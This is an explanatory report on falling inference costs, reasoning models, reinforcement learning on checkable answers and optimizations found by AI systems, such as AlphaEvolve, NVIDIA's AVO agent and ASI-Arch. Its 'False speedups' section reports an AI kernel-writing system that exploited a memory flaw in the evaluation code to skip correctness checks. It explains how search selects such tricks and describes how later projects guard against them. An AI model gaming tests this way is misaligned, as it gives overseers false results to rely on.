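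Users with little hardware can run a small sparse model such as DeepSeekMoE 16B, which fits on one 40-gigabyte GPU. Another option is distillation, in which a small dense model learns to imitate a large sparse one. Fedus and colleagues compressed a model with 3.8 billion parameters into one with 223 million this way, but the small model kept only about 30 percent of the improvement from using experts.

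## Cheaper inference and models that reason at length

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, as a preview in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. Writing out steps lets a transformer do more computation in sequence than its layers allow in one pass, but the operator pays for every token. A common explanation for the timing is that such models became practical only once tokens were cheap.

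### What 30,000 tokens cost

GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 from September 2022, according to price data from Epoch AI. A chain of thought of 30,000 tokens would have cost $1.80 at the first price and $0.60 at the second. Someone with a hard problem might pay that, but a $20 monthly subscription would have covered only 11 such answers at the higher price. The context window was a stricter limit, because the chain would have been almost 15 times as long as GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

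The best models are not much cheaper per token today. The two GPT-6.2 prices come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Price per million output tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, November 2021 | $60 | $1.80 |
| GPT-3, September 2022 | $20 | $0.60 |
| o1, 2024 | $60 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | $40 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | $10 | $0.30 |

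OpenAI launched o1 at the same price per token as GPT-3 three years earlier, so customers were willing to pay for long reasoning even without cheap tokens. The price of a given level of ability had fallen, though. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost about $0.07 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and scored 75 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3. At that rate, 30,000 tokens cost about a fifth of a cent.

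### Serving many users at once

Serving many users together lowers the cost per token, because the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. Older serving programs grouped requests into batches and started the next batch only when the longest answer was finished. If four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 2,000 tokens, the GPU keeps four places open for 2,000 steps but uses about a third of that capacity. Continuous batching fills a place with a new request as soon as an answer ends. Orca, the 2022 system that introduced the idea, served a model the size of GPT-3 with 36.9 times the throughput of NVIDIA's FasterTransformer at the same response time. The method suits reasoning models because their answers vary so much in length.

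The key-value cache limits how many users fit in GPU memory at once. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for one 30,000-token reasoning chain takes 9.8 gigabytes. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs have about 500 gigabytes left after storing the weights, which is enough for about 50 users. It would take roughly 300 to fully use an H100's computing capacity. Smaller caches and sparse attention therefore directly lower the price of long reasoning.

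Early programs also wasted much of the cache. They reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce. Kwon and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that only 20 to 38 percent of the reserved space held data for actual tokens. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of where each block is. A request takes a new block only when it has filled the last one, so with 16-token blocks it wastes space for at most 15 tokens. Several answers to the same question can also share the blocks that hold the question. The group's serving program, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, including Orca, at the same response time.

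### Speculative decoding

At 20 tokens a second, a 30,000-token chain of reasoning takes 25 minutes. Speculative decoding shortens the wait by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A small draft model quickly writes a few tokens, and the large model then checks them in one pass. That pass takes only slightly longer than producing one token, because most of the time goes into reading the weights.

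Speculative decoding does not change the probability of any output. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)). If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

| Token | Draft model, q | Large model, p | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
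|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the program rejects some of those proposals and gives the freed 0.2 of probability to B and C, which the draft model proposes too rarely. In general, a token is drafted and kept with probability min(p, q), and replacements add the missing p − min(p, q), so the total is p for every token.

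If the program accepts each drafted token with probability a and the draft has k tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google measured speedups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model, and DeepMind measured 2 to 2.5 times on one with 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3 drafts one extra token itself and writes 1.8 times as fast. The benefit shrinks when a GPU already serves enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the method saves time more reliably than money.

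### Shorter weights and smaller models

Serving a model can take fewer bits per weight than training it because the weights no longer change. GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. It compressed a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 bits per weight in about four GPU-hours. The weights then took 66 gigabytes instead of 350, so the model ran on a single A100 instead of five, and it generated tokens about 3.25 times as fast. Unlike speculative decoding, rounding changes the output slightly.

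Distillation replaces a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate its answers. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 worked answers, most of them reasoning written with the help of its R1 models, and trained smaller models on them. One with 7 billion parameters uses about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1. It solved 55.5 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1.

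*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that combined nearly all of these techniques. The rules allowed twelve hours on four small L4 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. The entry's model had 176 billion parameters, which take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it would not have fit without compression. Frieder removed some of its experts, stored the rest at 3 bits, repaired some of the damage through distillation, and moved part of the attention history to the computer's ordinary memory. A draft model trained on the agent's own work sped up text generation. The entry scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles.

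Most of these savings can be made only once. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy, and a weight cannot have less than one bit. Distillation has no such limit as long as the large models that supply the examples keep improving.

### Training on generated answers

Cheap inference also matters when training a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to problems that a program can check, for example by comparing a final number or running tests on code. Training then makes the successful answers more likely.

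DeepSeek's method works on groups of answers to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, training weights that answer by

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even though the GPUs have already generated all the answers.

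DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, in this way, starting from the base version of V3. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run took 10,400 steps, producing 5.3 million answers. The limit on answer length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The average length grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more, and accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

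The R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour. Preparing data for R1 and training it brought the total to $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for V3. If answers in the R1-Zero run averaged 8,000 tokens, the model generated 43 billion tokens. At about 10 FLOPs per active parameter per token, the run used 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, or 0.5 percent of V3's pretraining compute. Yet it took almost 4 percent as many GPU-hours as that pretraining, so each FLOP took roughly eight times as long. Part of the reason is that arithmetic units sit idle more when a model generates tokens than when it reads finished text.

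The Chinese company MiniMax designed its M1 model, released in June 2025, to use less computation for long answers. M1 has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Seven of every eight layers use a form of linear attention, in which the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text, and the eighth uses ordinary attention. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs about a quarter as many FLOPs as R1 to write 100,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning ran for three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost about $535,000.

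MiniMax released one version that can reason for up to 40,000 tokens and another for up to 80,000. They solved 83.3 and 86.0 percent of the AIME problems, so doubling the limit added only 2.7 percentage points. The company used separate programs to generate text and to train the model. The two computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and rewards stopped rising until the developers ran the output layer in 32-bit precision.

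### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

These figures use the price per token, which understates the cost of reasoning models because they generate more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. It estimates how fast that cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025, counting only models that offered the best score for their price when they were released. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming tasks.

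| Test | Annual fall | 90 percent interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | – | – |

Any company can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. Dividing out the 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs leaves about a threefold annual gain from algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. This estimate is fragile. Its interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and it dropped to 0.85, or no progress, when Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models. They suspect that many developers optimize for other goals, such as speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of efficiency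 progress differ by an order of magnitude.

Byrnes attributes most of the threefold rate to distillation. As the largest models improve, small models trained on their output reach scores that once required a large model. That would also explain why the price of achieving the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models are larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending per test. The effect was much smaller for the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the models better at mathematics and programming.

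Prices in 2026 have followed the same pattern. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices have fallen 600-fold since 2020, or about threefold a year. But a new flagship can cost more per token than the model before it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra in September as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task was about the same, and it scored slightly higher. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI's engineers say they have found a way to halve the cost of inference, as Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*.

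### ARC-AGI, from $4,560 a puzzle to 67 cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts.

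ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, or 57 million per puzzle across all the attempts in the larger run. At $80 per million tokens, the price of the later o3-pro, each puzzle would cost $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person to solve it. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, and ARC Prize has revised its cost estimate twice.

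| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

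The GPT-5 figures are from The Decoder, and those for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 are from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The cost fell 6,800-fold, from $4,560 to $0.67, in about a year and a half. Starting from $4,560 exaggerates the trend, because o3's last 12 percentage points took 172 times as much computation as the rest. Measured from the $26 run, the cost fell 39-fold and the score improved.

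Cheaper tokens explain only a small part of the larger figure, and most of the saving must have come from using far fewer tokens. If Opus 4.8 had used 57 million tokens per puzzle, a cost of $0.67 would mean a price of about one cent per million tokens, far below what any developer charges for a model of that quality.

By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, reached 87.5 percent in August, the same as o3's most expensive run. The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, was expensive again at first, with Opus 4.8 scoring 1.5 percent for about $10,000. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 models had reached 99.95 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution.

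### Price or training method

The rival explanation is that reasoning models came from applying reinforcement learning on checkable answers to better base models, and that price mattered little. Researchers knew that writing out steps helped models long before tokens became cheap. Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A 100-token answer cost about half a cent at the time. If price had been the only obstacle, people with valuable problems could have bought much longer answers once context windows allowed it.

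ARC Prize wrote of o3's result, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". It offered no experiment to prove this, and OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on some of the public puzzles. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. It links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing fits only roughly, since o1-preview appeared five months later.

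R1-Zero is much better evidence. Its AIME score rose fivefold over the training run, while its architecture, parameter count and cost per token stayed the same. Cheaper inference cannot explain that gain, which came from training the model to make use of a long answer.

Price matters more for the training itself. At GPT-3's 2021 price, 43 billion tokens of practice answers would have cost about $2.6 million. OpenAI could have afforded that once, but probably not for dozens of experiments. A weaker base model would have made training far more expensive. At a success rate of 15.6 percent, a group of 16 answers has about a 93 percent chance of containing at least one right answer, if all questions are equally hard. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about 2,700 answers per question for the same chance. That is 170 times as many, and they would cost more than $400 million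 at GPT-3's price. Better base models and cheaper tokens can therefore partly substitute for each other, since both lower the cost of finding a right answer to learn from.

The training method is therefore more likely to be the direct cause, though using it required long context windows and affordable sampling. Cheap inference contributed more to the spread of reasoning models than to their invention. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o4-mini reached 21 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro had needed roughly $11 a puzzle for a similar score. Paying a person to solve the puzzles cost less than using o1-pro.

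## Optimizations found by AI systems

People found almost all of the efficiency gains described so far. Since 2025, AI systems have also sped up the programs that train and run neural networks, usually through evolutionary search. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test checks the new version's results and measures its speed, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Because no person has to judge each attempt, the search can run for days.

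Several of these systems have improved code that experts had already optimized. FlashAttention went further by changing how attention's memory use grows with the length of a text. None of the AI-found optimizations below has yet made that kind of change to neural networks, although some have produced large speedups.

### AlphaEvolve and Amdahl's law

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a search system that uses two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make better suggestions. The system found a new way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the multiplication 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

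Amdahl's law connects the two figures. If an operation takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast (s = 1.23) saved 1 percent of the training time, so the kernel had taken up about 5 percent of that time (f = 0.053). Even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. A 1 percent saving would shorten a 54-day run, like DeepSeek-V3's, by 13 hours. This is worth a lot of money to a company that trains on Google's scale, but it makes feasible only those runs that were already within about 1 percent of the limit.

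*Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a more extreme example from a project by NVIDIA and the software company Cursor. Their agents wrote an attention kernel for reading prompts that was 84 percent faster than a version optimized by people. In a program serving Llama 3.1 8B, the new kernel made the first token of an answer arrive only 3 percent sooner, because this kind of attention takes up 2 to 5 percent of the time spent reading a prompt.

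FlashAttention sped up an operation that took a much larger share of the running time. It made attention three times as fast, which cut the training time of a small GPT-2 model from 4.7 to 2.7 days. If the two programs were otherwise equally fast, attention had taken more than 60 percent of the original time. Each such speedup shrinks the optimized operation's share of the running time, so a person or AI system that improves it further has less time left to save.

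AlphaEvolve made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5 percent faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming generation of TPUs.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and run. One of its managers says customers can now screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. A fourfold speedup alone would only cut two months to two weeks, so other savings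 probably contributed. Google DeepMind does not say how well optimized these programs were beforehand, so the gains are hard to compare with the 23 percent gain on one of Google's most important kernels.

### A faster attention kernel in seven days

Attention kernels are a hard test for AI systems because experts have spent years optimizing them. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent at NVIDIA worked on an attention kernel for the B200 GPU for seven days without human help. The agent had manuals for the chip and the source code of FlashAttention-4. It could freely read, write, test and measure code, but it could save a new version only if the results were correct and it was at least as fast as the best so far. It tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions.

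With causal attention, the kind language models use, the final kernel was 5.0 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. Without the causal mask, the differences on shorter texts were too small to measure reliably. The agent then adapted the kernel to grouped-query attention in only 30 minutes, and the adapted kernel was up to 9.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 7.0 percent faster than cuDNN.

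The largest single improvement was to the running softmax, which has to rescale its sums whenever there is a new maximum. The agent's earlier version first checked whether rescaling was necessary, and the check made groups of threads wait for each other. The new version always rescales, multiplying by 1 when the maximum has not changed. This made the kernel 8.1 percent faster without the causal mask and 1.6 percent faster with it. Another change gave more of the chip's fastest storage to the threads that rescale the output, because they had been running out of space. It added 2.1 percent to the kernel's speed without the mask and almost nothing with it.

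Chen and colleagues measured only the forward pass, but training also requires the backward pass. They used texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and compared the kernels in the same settings the agent had used for its search. The agent's kernel peaked at 1,668 trillion FLOPs a second, 74 percent of the chip's rated speed. Six months later, the kernel by Stashuk and colleagues reached 1,787 trillion.

When computing time limits the length of a text, a 10.5 percent speedup in attention allows a text about 5 percent longer, because attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the length. For example, a limit of 32,768 tokens would rise to about 34,400. The 32.5 percent speedup from AlphaEvolve would raise the limit by 15 percent. Neither speedup changes how much memory attention needs.

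Agents can also write good kernels for newer operations. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 245 submissions, whose tasks included a form of linear attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention. The SyFI team's agents wrote every line of its kernels. Working without human direction, they placed first in the linear attention task and third in the sparse attention task. An entry for which people suggested what to try next came second.

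In the Cursor and NVIDIA project, agents worked on 235 kernels for three weeks and produced an average speedup of 38 percent over code that a single AI agent had already optimized. The new kernels were faster in 149 cases. The agents did less well against a stronger baseline, NVIDIA's library. Their kernel for ordinary matrix multiplication reached 86 percent of the library's speed, although it was up to 9 percent faster on some of the small matrices that matter for generating text.

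### Why one test shows 52-fold and another 10 percent

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without failing the correctness tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup.

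In June 2026, Anthropic found that the timings depended on which processor ran the test. It repeated the test on the same processor for every model, averaging about 30 attempts for each.

| Model | First published | Re-run, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0× | 4.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
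| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6× |

Anthropic has published three figures for Mythos Preview, 42, 52 and 61, but every version of the test shows rapid improvement over the year. Scores depend on persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 mainly because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

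The 52-fold and 10 percent speedups are not directly comparable, because the two tests left different amounts of room for improvement. The largest possible speedup is the starting program's running time divided by the shortest time the hardware allows. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71 percent of the B200's rated speed, so a kernel that does the same arithmetic on that chip can be at most about 1.4 times as fast. A program that uses 1 percent of a chip's capacity could become 100 times as fast, and after a 52-fold speedup it would use 52 percent, less than FlashAttention-4 used before the agent at NVIDIA began its work.

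In another Anthropic test, its hardest kernel-writing task, further speedups quickly become harder to find. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so the last 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. The best attempt by Mythos 5 reached a 431-fold speedup, 1.4 times what Anthropic expects from a person in 40 hours.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training and recommends comparing models with each other and with people. In 2025, Opus 4 did about as well as a person could in a working day, and a year later Mythos Preview did more than ten times better. The test measures how well a model can find and fix inefficiencies in a program, but it provides little information about how many remain in the programs that companies use to train their largest models.

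### False speedups

Evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest, including programs that exploit a mistake in the test. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. Outside testers could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana said it had found other loopholes too and had made its tests stricter.

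The search can easily select a mistake like this. If real optimizations make a kernel 1.3 times as fast and a trick makes it appear 50 times as fast, the search will build on the trick in every later round.

Newer projects take more precautions against false speedups. Lin and colleagues used a benchmark that calculates the fastest time the chip could physically achieve and rejects any faster result. It also checks for programs that return a stored answer instead of recomputing it. The time limit catches impossible speedups, but detecting a false speedup of a plausible 20 percent would require a separate check of the kernel's results. Chen and colleagues gave zero to any kernel with incorrect output, however fast it was.

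Designs for whole neural networks are harder to check, because a new design has no correct output to compare with. The usual danger is that information from later tokens leaks into the prediction of earlier ones, which makes a model look far better than it is. One test is to alter the later tokens and see whether the outputs at earlier positions change.

### Neural networks designed by AI systems

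AI-designed architectures are more likely than faster kernels to unlock new capabilities. A faster kernel computes the same function as before, whereas a new architecture can change how computation and memory grow with sequence length, as linear attention did.

The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, the July 2025 version of the paper, reported 106 record-setting designs and compared them to Move 37, a famous unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105.

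ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention that corrects the entries in its fixed-size memory as it reads. Language models proposed changes, wrote the code, trained the resulting networks and analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. The initial 1,773 experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six each.

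The table shows average accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters. The search had used the first group of tests, but not the second, to choose designs.

| Design | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best of the five AI designs | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest of the five AI designs | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

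Xu and colleagues emphasize that their best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's improvement. The gain was mostly on the tests used in the search, where it was 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on new tests.

Differences this small could be partly chance. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points lower, mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on a single set of yes-or-no questions. Since one test can move the average by half a point, a 0.97-point lead is weak evidence. However, all five AI designs scored higher than DeltaNet on the new tests except one, so it is more likely that some of the improvement is real.

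Replication has been limited. Xu and colleagues ran shorter versions of the search twice with a different language model, and both runs improved at about the same rate. This shows that the search reliably improves its own score, but it does not confirm that the designs are better. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports a gain nearly three times that of Mamba2. It shares ASI-Arch's baseline, its 0.34-point gain for Mamba2 and its number of notes from about 100 papers, so it looks like a continuation of that work rather than an independent check.

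Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a more careful comparison using a much stronger model. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific specialties and let them propose changes to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer linear attention architecture designed by people. Every candidate got the same training compute, so a design that needed more arithmetic per token was trained on fewer tokens.

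The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, smaller memory. The original design stores what it has read in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the query. The new memory is a vector that contributes the same information to every query. When the two together predict a token's value wrongly, the network updates the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. An earlier version updated the matrix first. It predicted text better but got worse at retrieval and common-sense questions, so one of the agents tried reversing the order.

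With 150 million parameters, the new design retrieved facts from a text correctly 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent for Gated DeltaNet-2. With 1.3 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, 67.3 percent compared with 66.9 percent. The larger model scored higher than Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test. On common-sense questions, it scored 1.9 points higher than Gated DeltaNet-2 but only 0.6 points higher than the best of the other human designs.

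The choice of score shaped what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only text prediction, the search produced a design that did much better on one of the two text collections used for scoring but worse on the other, as well as on retrieval and common-sense questions.

People had already given linear attention a fixed-size memory, and the agents in both searches looked for better ways to use it. Neither search changed how computation grows with the length of a text. Xu and colleagues classified about half of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs as coming directly from published human research.

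AlphaEvolve found one algorithm with a lower growth rate. It multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best earlier method, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needs 49. When a program applies the algorithm recursively to blocks of a large matrix, the number of multiplications grows as the width of the matrix to the power of 2.792, instead of 2.807 with Strassen's method. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, this saves at most 13 percent of the multiplications. The algorithm has little direct use in training, because neural networks mostly use real numbers and the matrix units of GPUs multiply in the ordinary way.

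### Could a search find the next FlashAttention?

A search that rewards speed may discard ideas that would remove a limit other than speed. For example, the attention method by Rabe and Staats saved memory but was slower than standard attention, so an agent could not have saved it as a new version under the rule that Chen and colleagues used. The architecture searches had similar rules. ASI-Arch stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, and Liu and colleagues rejected candidates whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

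FlashAttention itself would have passed, because it was also faster. A search that counted FLOPs would have rejected it for its extra arithmetic. A search for the longest text a model can train on with 40 gigabytes of memory would have kept both methods. So automatic search doesn't rule out such discoveries, but what it can find depends heavily on the score people choose.

It is hard to test whether today's agents could have invented FlashAttention. NVIDIA's agent could read the FlashAttention-4 code, and any recent language model probably learned about the method in training. An agent that starts from standard attention and arrives at processing in blocks with a running softmax may be recalling the method rather than inventing it.

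Another obstacle is that most experiments are small. Networks with 20 million parameters take little enough compute to train by the thousand, but an idea that helps only in large models will look useless in them. For instance, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. Small experiments can also overstate an idea's value, as the shrinking lead of Context-First DeltaNet in retrieval suggests.

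Agents can now optimize more than single kernels. Kamahori and colleagues describe VibeServe, a system that writes the entire program for serving a language model, including the scheduler and key-value cache management. Its programs only matched the standard ones on a common setup, but were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual setups that engineers had not optimized. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that can change a network's data, objective or architecture during training.

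Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presents a general-purpose processor that AI systems designed, from the instruction set to the final layout. The company says the processor does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a modern processor core. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them for tuning. Holding back the other 15 makes the result more credible than a score on the tuning programs alone. But the figure comes from a design ready for manufacture, not a finished chip.

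Making fast kernels easier to write could matter more for new architectures than for old ones. A new kind of attention may lose Hooker's hardware lottery only because nobody has written good code for it. If an agent can write a fast kernel in a few days, more designs will get a fair test. The contest kernels for linear and sparse attention show that agents can do this for existing designs. In Liu and colleagues' project, a new design could be trained only after an agent had written an implementation fast enough to pass the speed limit.

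Many small gains can also add up to a large one. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes how an agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy found about 20 improvements to a program he had already tuned carefully. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11 percent, an average of about 0.6 percent each, and they also worked on larger models. Six rounds would halve the training time if each cut it by the same percentage as the first.

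That condition is hard to meet for kernels, because the chip limits their speed. In the seven-day run at NVIDIA, the first 20 versions brought most of the improvement, and the last 20 brought only small refinements. Improvements to architectures, data and training methods have no such obvious limit, because they can reduce the amount of computation needed instead of performing the same computation faster.

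The clearest case of an AI-found optimization enabling a new capability comes from quantum computing. AlphaEvolve designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier optimized ones, and Google DeepMind says this made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on its Willow processor. Errors build up with every operation on a quantum processor, and a circuit with too many errors gives no usable result, however long it runs. AlphaEvolve's search needed only a number to improve, and here that number measured circuit error, the obstacle to running the simulations.

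For language models, several quantities limit progress at once. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements and that AI systems can increasingly make these themselves. But it also applies Amdahl's law to its own organization, where the time people needed to review code became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that AI assistance was meaningfully speeding up its work but was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

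## Measuring the gains as multiples of computing power

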